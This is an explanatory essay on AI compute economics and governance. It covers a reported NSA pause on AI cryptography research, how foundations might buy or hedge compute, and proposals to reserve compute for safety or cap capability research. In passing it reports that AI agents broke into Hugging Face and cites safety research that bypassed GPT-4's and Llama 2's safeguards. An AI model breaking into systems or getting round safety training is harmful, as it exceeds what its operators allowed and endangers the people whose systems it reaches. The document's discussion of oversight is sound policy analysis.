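*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google had also paused. Google's research had come to a near standstill in November. One of the sources said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause, but writes that it is unclear whether every company agreed.

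Anthropic and OpenAI neither announced nor denied a pause in their joint statement. They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That could mean some testing continued, or it could describe their normal practice. The lattice papers also leave this unclear, since the models may have finished that work before October.

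The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules. According to Geo News, it may require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, ask to see significant code-breaking results first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule could shut out many of the best reviewers, because AI companies employ foreign experts. One source said the government might even classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it.

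The agency has a conflict of interest because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American systems. If it learned of a weakness first, it could use it for spying before telling anyone to fix it. So far, it has warned the public sooner than the companies expected. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers have little trust in the agency, but calls it the most useful source of technical information in the affair.

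### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, opposes slowing cryptography research. In the Fortune article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) writes that cryptographers trust a system only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. AI adds a powerful new way to test systems, and it may also help researchers prove how much computing an attack must take.

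Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about how and when they disclose a weakness, and she welcomes coordination with security agencies. But she argues that delaying discovery, unlike delaying publication, would mean a pause by legitimate researchers that wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same thing, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. The article discloses that she cofounded a company that sells encryption products. The company would benefit from greater investment in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the argument approvingly in their joint statement.

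Officials still have good reasons for caution. VandeHei reports that some in the intelligence agencies fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A software company can patch a flaw within weeks, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and some devices can never be updated. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a spy agency recorded a message this year that must stay secret for ten years. If a practical attack appears in three years, the message will be exposed for the remaining seven, even if everyone has switched to new systems by then, and each year the attack is delayed would shorten that exposure by a year.

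The disagreement is largely about how an adversary would get the attack. A pause helps if the adversary would have to steal it from an American company, because there is less to steal. But if the adversary would find the attack independently at about the same time, a pause only deprives defenders of warning. Soghoian takes the second view, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

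One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the company has lost about two-thirds of its lead in this field. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity, which would make the loss about a third. Both calculations assume that Chinese developers are working on the same problems and would solve them as soon as their models were good enough.

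The case for a pause also depends on which systems the models attack. The NSA has already told people to stop using RSA and elliptic curves, so a better attack on them would mostly make that move more urgent. Organizations are about to spend years moving to the replacements, so finding a weakness in those now would save far more trouble than finding it in 2030. A pause limited to the old systems would keep most of that benefit while reducing what a thief could take. But if the pause covers cryptography research in general, as the Reuters account suggests, it stops the most useful defensive work along with the most dangerous work. Sam Altman accepts that the choice belongs to the government, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

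### Defensive work at the owner's discretion

The AI models in this case were very good at cryptography research, but a charity with $100 million to spend on that research could not have bought access to them in November, because the companies were not selling it at any price. The charity could have paid people to check the published papers, rented chips to run weaker models, or offered Anthropic a list of systems worth testing. Anthropic would have decided what to do with the list, and if the reports of a pause are right, the NSA would also have had a say by then.

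Yet Anthropic used its best models for defense without a customer paying for it. It tested the lattice systems as part of finding out what its models could do, and it published evidence in favor of some systems and an attack on others. Both companies reported the more serious weaknesses to the government. This is some evidence against the fear that a leading developer would use all its best AI labor for customers and capability research.

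The companies had reasons to care because the same cryptography protects them. They had planned to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They have less at stake in an old radio protocol used to control a water utility's pumps. The utility has a strong reason to want that protocol tested, but would have to persuade a developer to test it.

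## A funder's plan to buy AI labor when it matters most

In 2026, anyone with enough money could buy most kinds of AI labor, although no charity could buy the models that found the weaknesses in cryptography. A foundation could therefore save its money and buy a great deal of AI labor once AI systems can do most defensive work. Cotra discussed such a plan with 80,000 Hours in 2025, when she was still at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described it as holding billions of dollars until the critical period and then spending them extremely fast on compute.

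More than 80 percent of the foundation's grant money was going to people's salaries at the time. Cotra thought that within a few years AI systems might do better work than most of these people. In that case, she thought, the foundation should spend most of its money on renting chips or buying inference from developers, to do much the same mix of research, policy analysis and advocacy. She was unsure how keen the developers would be to help, since they could use the same AI labor to make products for customers, few of whom want to pay for biodefense or moral philosophy.

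The Claude agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment cost about $22 an hour. At that rate, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours of work, roughly what 22,000 people would do working full time for a year. Open Philanthropy's AI team had 45 members, so each would have had to find useful work for the equivalent of about 500 full-time workers.

Cotra wanted the foundation to build up to this gradually. It already paid for ChatGPT subscriptions and usage credits for many grantees, and she suggested accounting for this spending separately so that staff could see whether it was growing as fast as AI was improving. Grantees would repeatedly test whether AI could do their jobs. If AI turned out very good at mathematics, for example, the foundation might fund more mathematical kinds of safety research, because each dollar would buy more of it.

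The foundation has since moved somewhat in this direction. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it now encourages grantees to consider larger compute budgets and higher salaries. It made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The organization can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and need for compute, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

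### Will the best models stay on sale?

A foundation that saves its money for the critical period is betting that developers will still sell it AI labor. Cotra thought they probably would, at least at the beginning, because none of the leading companies had much protection from competition. It was hard to say which company was ahead, since one might have the better model for programming while another's was better at other tasks. If one of them withdrew its best model, its customers could switch to a rival.

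The company would also have to explain the lost profits to its investors. Wiblin pointed out that it could hardly reassure them by telling them about its secret superintelligence, because word would get out. Cotra added that a chief executive who wanted such a system for personal power would be working against the investors anyway.

She noted that a few years earlier, OpenAI had been far enough ahead that a monopoly, or a market with only two companies, had seemed more plausible. Her forecast therefore depends on competition remaining close, which could change.

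The events of 2026 mostly support Cotra. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing strong general models to the public, even as AI sped up their own research. When they withheld a model, it was usually because it could help attackers, and the US government was sometimes involved. Cotra's argument from competition does not cover these cases, because a rival's success gives a company a reason to sell its programming model but gives the National Security Agency little reason to think a code-breaking model is safe to sell.

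Accelerating growth could also end the competition. If two companies grow at a steady 2 percent, the ratio between them stays the same. But if growth speeds up as a company gets more capable, from 2 percent to 4 percent and then 8 percent, the company that reaches each stage first increases its relative lead.

For illustration, suppose that a company's capability is proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of months until its growth would become infinite. (No real company would get that far, but the formula is a simple way to describe accelerating growth.) Capability doubles between *m* = 12 and *m* = 6, which takes six months. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that takes a month and a half. A rival on the same curve, one month behind, has *m* + 1 months to go, so the leader's advantage is

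(*m* + 1) / *m*.

With twelve months to go, the leader is about 8 percent ahead. With three months to go it is 33 percent ahead, and with one month to go it is twice as capable as the rival. The gap in capability grows even though the rival stays one month behind throughout and neither company makes a mistake or a lucky discovery.

Cotra's version of this argument assumes that the companies do not interact. In practice, they hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and rent each other chips, which helps the trailing company catch up. But the leader could cut off some of this help, and would have more reason to do so as its lead grew.

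### Hedging against expensive compute

Cotra suggested that a foundation prepare for high prices by putting part of its money into assets that gain value when compute becomes more expensive, such as Nvidia shares, other AI-related shares or the chips themselves.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and compute costs $5 per chip-hour, so it could buy 200 million hours today. The price then triples to $15. If the foundation has kept everything in cash, it can now buy only 67 million hours. If it had put half its money into assets that also tripled, that half would have grown to $1.5 billion, and the whole fund would be worth $2 billion, enough to buy 133 million hours.

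More generally, let *h* be the share of the fund in these assets, *k* the factor by which they rise and *m* now the factor by which compute rises. The fund can then buy

(1 − *h* + *hk*) / *m*

times as much compute as before. With half its money in the assets, the foundation would need them to rise fivefold to make up fully for a tripling in the price of compute. Alternatively, it could put everything into assets that rise exactly as fast as compute.

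The hedge works less well if the assets and the price of compute do not move together. The table shows what happens to the half-hedged fund in four cases.

| Price of compute | Value of the assets | Value of the fund | Compute it can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | Triples | $2 billion | 67% of the original amount |
| Triples | Rises by half | $1.25 billion | 42% |
| Triples | Falls by a quarter | $875 million | 29% |
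| Falls by half | Falls by 80% | $600 million | 120% |

In the third case the foundation would have done better with cash, which would still have bought 33 percent of the original amount.

The last case is an AI crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much to safety funders, since money would be worth much less to them in that world. The table partly supports this, because the smaller fund buys more compute than before. Salaries would not fall by half, though, and a foundation that still spent most of its money on people would have to cut its grants. It makes sense to hedge the money meant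 for compute and keep the money meant for salaries in something safer.

Some funders may already have more of this hedge than they want. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety, have a lot of their wealth in AI. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven cofounders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both listings went ahead, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*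 (2026).

Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' breach of Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A foundation that holds AI shares to pay for such work profits when the companies under investigation do well. It can reduce this conflict of interest by owning chips or shares in chipmakers instead of developers.

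Developers' shares are a doubtful hedge against rising compute rents, because developers are among the biggest buyers of compute. If rents rise because AI labor has become very profitable, Anthropic's shares may rise too. But a fire at a chip factory would raise both rents and Anthropic's costs, and its shares might fall just when the foundation needs the money.

### Why chip shares can fall while compute stays expensive

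Even chipmakers' shares do not always follow the price of compute. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Chip rents kept rising for most of that time, although brokers reported some unsold capacity in late November. A foundation that held chip shares as a hedge would have lost money while the compute it wanted to buy became more expensive.

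The rent of a chip depends mainly on current supply and demand. A share in Nvidia is a claim on the company's profits over many years. If investors come to expect a glut of chips in 2028, the shares fall immediately, but a hospital renting a chip today still pays today's price. Higher interest rates can also lower the share price by making distant profits worth less today.

Some bad news for chipmakers is good news for people who already own chips. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, about the returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. If construction slows, Nvidia sells fewer new chips and its shares should fall. But chips that are already running face less competition, so their rents should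 rise. A defender most needs the hedge when rents rise, and holding Nvidia shares could then make the problem worse.

Shares also protect a foundation only against scarcity that investors have not foreseen. If everyone already expected rents to triple by 2028, Nvidia's share price would reflect the added profit, and a foundation that bought now would see no extra gain when rents tripled. The prices of two-year chip contracts suggest that in 2026 investors expected nothing close to a tripling. The hedge may therefore be a good one for a foundation that takes the critical period more seriously than most investors do, if the foundation is right.

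The hedge could still work over several years despite two months of falling prices. Chip shares and chip rents both depend on demand for AI, and a large, lasting shortage of compute would probably raise Nvidia's profits. But a foundation cannot choose when the critical period comes, so it might have to sell its shares when they are down, even if the hedge works on average over ten years.

### Owning the chips

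Cotra's most extreme suggestion was that a foundation could own chips, rent them to businesses in normal times and take them back for defensive work in the critical period. A rise in rents would not hurt the foundation, because it would already own the chips. It would earn more from its tenants before taking the chips back, though it would give up that higher rent for every hour it used them itself.

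Charities have run or paid for chips before. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative built a cluster of 1,024 H100s for nonprofit life sciences research and lets researchers compete for time on it, according to its *Chan Zuckerberg Foundation Accelerating and Scaling Biological Sciences with AI*. Renting that many H100s for a year at the March 2026 contract price would cost about $21 million. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1.44 million over three years for a cluster used by Jacob Steinhardt's lab and other safety researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios*.

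These clusters serve researchers all the time. A cluster that serves paying tenants until an emergency is harder to run, partly because of the contracts. Large customers want to rent for four or five years. A foundation that agreed to this would have a steady income, but the critical period might begin and end before the foundation could use its own chips. Month-to-month contracts would let it take the chips back quickly, but it might have no tenants during a glut.

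Chips also age, and rents for the oldest ones fell between 2024 and 2026 while rents for the newest rose. A foundation that bought chips in 2026 for a critical period in 2032 would probably have to replace them at least once. It would also need a data center, electricity and people who can run the machines. Shares have none of these problems, and a foundation can sell them in a day. The foundation might sensibly hold mostly shares at first and buy chips as the critical period seems to get closer, although by then other buyers may also have noticed that it is approaching.

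### Finding a model to run on them

Chips are of little use without a good model. As Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a foundation that owns chips would have to make deals with developers to run their latest models. A developer would worry that someone might steal the model's parameters, and would have to trust the foundation's data center as much as its own.

Developers already run their models on chips that belong to other companies. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent xAI's data centers. The foundation could make a simpler deal by renting its chips to a developer and taking part of the payment in AI labor at an agreed rate. If the contract fixed the number of hours of work from the best model the developer has on sale, a later rise in prices would not reduce that number. The foundation would need enough chips to interest a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. It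 would also still depend on the developer to honor the contract when chip-hours had become far more valuable.

A foundation could run an open-weight model without such a deal, for as long as its chips last. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, a defender with a downloaded model could have kept working. No company could withdraw the model, though a government could make using it illegal.

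The drawback is that the model is older or weaker. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, an open-weight model with that lag can handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can. In cybersecurity, where the lag is six to seven months, it can handle tasks about a third as long. If task length doubles every two months instead, those fractions fall to a quarter and about a tenth.

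These estimates also compare open-weight models with closed models on sale, but developers have better models in testing. An open-weight model four months behind the closed models on sale might be more than six months behind what Anthropic's staff can use.

How much this matters depends on the work. A model that can already check laboratory air filters for design errors will still be able to next year, and the open-weight version may be much cheaper. For jobs that a program can check, such as finding a proof or a patch that passes its tests, a foundation might do better with many attempts by the cheaper model. More attempts help much less if the task is too long for the model to complete, or if a person has to read every answer. Research on the dangers of the newest systems may also require access to those systems.

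Defenders can also retrain open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases some of its models openly, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its training service for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It wants researchers to study, among other things, whether training can improve skills such as detecting attacks and hardening software while adding little to a model's ability to break into systems. If it can, a foundation with its own chips could make a general model better at defense than expected for its age.

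However, a foundation cannot be sure that companies will keep releasing open-weight models. These companies also compete for chips and customers, and may decide that a model good enough to speed up AI research is too valuable or too dangerous to give away. The foundation would still have the last good model it had downloaded, but that model would fall further behind newer ones every month.

### Donated and public compute

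Safety researchers can also ask others for compute. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million of compute over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that cloud companies in Nvidia's partner program will supply it from data centers in Britain, but Nvidia had not yet chosen the companies or agreed on terms. Most of the compute will go to the wider British safety community. Some will go to Imperial College and to two groups, BOLD and SOFAIR, which Oxford and University College London lead, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

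At the two B200 rents that index firms reported in late 2026, $50 million a year would rent about 640 to 860 of these chips continuously. That would be a lot for university researchers, who often have only a few. But the pledge protects them from scarcity only if it is for a fixed amount of computing. If Nvidia delivers $50 million worth each year at the market price, and rents triple, the researchers will get a third as many hours. If the contracts specify a fixed number of chip-hours, Nvidia and its partners will bear the cost of the increase. Dina notes that Nvidia has valued its donation at $250 million without explaining how it calculated the figure. The terms had not been settled in October, so the researchers still had a chance to ask for chip-hours.

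Nvidia can supply chips, but it cannot give researchers the latest Claude or GPT model to run on them. The pledged chips suit part of the planned work, research on the security of open models, but would be less useful to a team that wanted to study the best closed models.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has run a smaller program for years. It gives researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, along with a support team. Renting the same capacity would cost about $3.6 million a year at the late-2026 median price for chips of that generation. Even these few hundred older chips have supported useful safety research, including an automatic way to get past GPT-4's safety training and a simple lie detector for language models. One team showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to remove most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model.

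Getting onto the cluster is difficult, though. By September 2025, the only new outside users it accepted were researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, another funder, according to Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. According to the center's application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, applications are closed and the center has given priority to professors because capacity is limited. When compute is free, more people want it than can have it, and whoever runs the cluster has to choose among them. A good researcher without the right job or grant may get nothing, even if she is willing to pay.

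Public programs choose projects by committee. The first call of the NAIRR Pilot, an American program that gives researchers access to computing, favored work on safe and trustworthy AI. *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* asked researchers based in the United States for proposals of up to three pages, which is short by academic standards. Staff from the participating computing centers would review them. But a review process that works well for a year-long project may be too slow if the best available model changes every two months.

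### How fast a foundation can spend

Saving a billion dollars for the critical period also does little good if a foundation takes most of that period to approve the grants. Cotra said that at Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually found an opportunity and wrote up the case for a manager, who then had to persuade someone more senior. A grant might pass through as many as four layers. She thought nobody would trust a junior employee to start a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor, and she did not know what the right process would be.

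Wiblin said that if he ran such a fund, he might hesitate for a long time, because the first signs of an intelligence explosion could be a false alarm and the foundation would have spent $10 billion for nothing. Cotra agreed that this could easily happen. She was most concerned about a world in which AI was superb at mathematics and safety research but still poor at making grants. The foundation's staff would not have felt the change in their own jobs, and might not believe that the time to spend had come. If AI had already automated much of the foundation, they would notice sooner, and they might have the equivalent of 1,000 people to help choose projects.

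Foundations can move quickly in an emergency. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its charitable arm had promised them, or feared they would. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks, but she could not look into any of them very deeply. Her later program for testing AI agents was much more careful and gave out about $25 million. She conceded that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much with less effort. A foundation would need 40 programs of that size to spend $1 billion.

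Approval has become somewhat faster since then. Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations. Astralis Foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks in its autumn 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million. Eight weeks is still about 15 percent of a twelve-month critical period. If the price of compute doubled every six months, a fixed-dollar grant would buy almost a fifth less compute after that wait.

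People who can judge grants are also scarce. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but most of the money is held up because there are so few advisers. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but the claim is plausible, since an adviser who can properly assess $50 million of grants a year would need 20 years to assess $1 billion.

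A foundation can make some of these decisions in advance. Coefficient Giving has already approved the $52 million that Resolution will get if its hiring goes well and it needs the compute, so the foundation should not have to investigate again before paying. It could do the same with much larger sums, for example by agreeing to pay for a grantee's inference as soon as AI agents pass a test based on the grantee's own work. The tests that Cotra wanted grantees to repeat would then show when to release the money. Paying in stages, and checking the results before each new payment, would limit the loss from a false alarm.

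## Proposals to reserve compute for safety

Safety teams and outside buyers get only the AI labor that a developer's executives decide to give or sell them. Several proposals would limit that discretion by setting aside compute or money for safety in advance. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was an early version that covered only its own chips. Later proposals would cover the whole industry, and they differ in what they reserve, when they take effect and who checks compliance.

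### Budgets, minimums and triggers

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024.

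A company could spend a third of its research budget on safety while using much less than a third of its research compute for it. A company with roughly Anthropic's 2025 costs, $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for staff, would have to spend about $2.3 billion on safety. If half of its staff costs went to safety, it would need to add only about $0.9 billion of compute, or a fifth of its research compute. The call also covers much more than alignment, including work on bias and on AI-driven influence campaigns. It does not set a start date or name an inspector.

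The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has made more detailed proposals. In July 2026 its researchers called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a few weeks later, proposes rules that the United States could adopt on its own. One would require each leading developer to use at least 70 percent of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Without the customer minimum, the safety minimum might not slow capability research, because a company could meet it by taking chips from its customers.

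In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for models to improve more slowly, though he does not want to stop training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. It proposes three steps: give evaluators employee-like access inside each company, have companies in democratic countries adopt common limits, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed only to the first step.

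None of these steps sets a share of compute. Amodei would give safety researchers more time, which can help as much as more chips. A team with 6 percent of research compute for two years before a dangerous model arrives can run about as many experiments as a team with 12 percent for one year. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve its lead.

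ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ties the share to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The trigger comes from comparing disasters. The worst nuclear accident did about $700 billion of damage, while the worst AI attack so far, which ptd takes to be the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, did $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. If danger doubles with every five points, damage rises from $4.5 billion to $700 billion in about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, which gives 205.

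ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate, and a commitment triggered at 205 would come very late. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at about 210. Five points used to correspond to one doubling of the length of the tasks that models can complete, which now takes about four months. Safety teams would then have about four months with the larger share before such a system arrived. ptd admits that the proposal is not enough and hopes mainly to set a precedent.

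In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposed capping the compute a company uses for capability research instead of reserving compute for safety. The company would choose how to use the rest.

| Proposal | What it fixes | When it binds | Who checks or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | No date | Nobody named |
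| AI Futures Project, August | At least 70% of all compute for customers and 25% for safety | When AI can fully automate software engineering, with smaller trials now | Outside auditors |
| Amodei | A slower pace of capability gains | Evaluators' access now, limits after coordination | Evaluators inside each company |
| ptd | 25% of compute for safety, rising later | At a capability score of 205 | Companies, perhaps under government pressure |
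| Dean and Larsen | A cap on capability research, such as 15% of compute | January 2027 in their example | An outside auditor |

A calendar date is hard to dispute, but it may come too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues wanted government rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow. Such rules require reliable measurements of AI capabilities, including those of unreleased models. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed a milestone, it may have passed a more dangerous one too.

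### How a company would account for its chips

Dean and Larsen's method starts with a log of every job the company runs on its chips, including how many chip-hours it took and what it was for. A research job's entry also identifies its owner, code and data, and links to the AI agent that started it and any jobs it started. These links matter because one request from a researcher may lead an agent to launch dozens of experiments.

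The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and estimates how much capacity sat idle. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety.

This is the hardest step, since much safety work also makes models more capable. Gan also considers safety research harder to identify than training or inference. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can exactly capture what improves a model. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncapped, and would not worry much about work that uses little compute.

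Overcounting could discourage safer projects, though. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, would fall under the cap and compete with work expected to produce larger capability gains. A company trying to keep up with its competitors might cut the safer project first.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute, which would avoid the need to separate safety research from other research. An auditor could check the total more easily than the split, but if safety experiments count as research, they would have to compete with other experiments for compute under the cap.

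The AI Futures Project's August plan relies on publication instead. A company would have to publish the code and results of its reserved safety work, with limited exceptions. If it used the reserved compute for capability research, its rivals would share the results without using any compute of their own. But researchers might avoid working with the company's real production code, because publication would reveal it, and their safety work would then be less useful. The plan would therefore start by reserving about 5 percent of compute, which would do no great harm even if all of it went to capability research. The project's forecasts assume that safety work using 25 percent of compute would still advance capabilities as much as an additional 5 percent used directly for capability research.

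In the third step, the company publishes its split, perhaps every two weeks. This would show whether safety's share falls during a large training run, which Anthropic's single week of data could not. The report would include an estimated error rate and describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work. Larger projects would be more likely to be selected, and one that used a tenth of all the compute classed as non-capability would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once.

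Dean and Larsen propose that companies first report these figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. Companies could still misreport, so the fourth step is a third-party audit.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that an auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see do what the company claims and that the company is not using others. He argues that nearly any rule for slowing AI needs both checks, including rules that do not mention compute. For example, a ban on using the newest models for research has little effect if a company can run them on chips that nobody monitors.

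Governments may not have people who can check how companies use their compute. Bengio and colleagues doubted in 2023 that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate advanced systems, and wanted developers to bear the burden of proving their systems safe. Independent auditors working inside a company could help, but they would still depend on its logs and engineers. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the share Anthropic probably devotes to safety. An audit that accurate could enforce a cap on capability research, but it could not detect whether a small safety share had doubled.

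### Where the freed compute would go

The blog version of the proposal, by Larsen and Dean (2026), gives two illustrative splits of a company's compute.

| Use | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

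The company moves 46 percent of its compute out of capability research. Of those 46 percentage points, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers, and 7 to non-capability research. All three uses grow about 2.7-fold, as they would if the company divided the freed chips in proportion to each use's existing share.

Safety research would therefore get less than a sixth of the freed compute, and its final share would be at most 11 percent, compared with 25 percent under the August plan. A cap on capability research removes the strongest competing demand for the chips, but it does not require the company to do more safety research. Because customer demand exceeds capacity, executives might give safety even less than in the example.

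By a rough estimate using Greenblatt's formula, cutting capability research's share of compute from 66 to 20 percent, with labor unchanged, would slow software progress to about 58 percent of its previous pace. The actual slowdown would be greater, because AI agents do much of the research and their chips also count toward the cap.

But a cap set as a percentage of total compute allows capability researchers more compute as the total grows, the reverse of the problem with OpenAI's pledge. If a company's compute triples every year, researchers limited to 20 percent of it would have as much after about 13 months as they had with 66 percent before the cap, and probably better AI workers to use it. Larsen and Dean's model gives a similar figure, with a 15 percent cap from January 2027 delaying the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent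 an AI takeover and would use it to set up stronger rules.

The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research.

### Antitrust law and the power to impose a share

A developer can limit its capability research without asking anyone, but it will hesitate if its rivals do not do the same. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did too. Companies that agree on such a step risk breaking the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade.

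About a week after Amodei published his essay, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. They based the complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

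Whether an agreement between companies would harm subscribers depends partly on which use of chips it cuts. If companies agreed to take compute for safety from customers, subscribers would get less service or pay more, which looks like the harm antitrust law exists to prevent. If they agreed to move chips from capability research to customers, subscribers would wait longer for better models but get more use of the current ones. A court might still object to this second agreement, but the companies would have a better defense.

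Critics dispute that the companies need special treatment. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already recognize genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether agencies should issue clearer guidance. The *Lawfare* article argues that legal uncertainty alone discourages companies from cooperating, even where the law might allow it.

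Publishing audited figures on how companies split their compute between safety and other work could reduce the need for an agreement, because each company could see what its rivals were doing and decide whether to match them. A government mandate would reduce that need further, since companies that obey a law do not have to negotiate shares with one another.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a slowdown today with little preparation. A commenter on the project's blog objects that agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and that no statute mentions compute allocation. The project itself accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress to act. A new law might take longer to pass than the critical period lasts.

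### Companies outside the rule

Any rule of this kind helps the companies it does not cover, because the covered companies slow down and have more AI labor to sell. A start-up below the size threshold could buy some of the freed compute as ordinary inference and use it for its own capability research.

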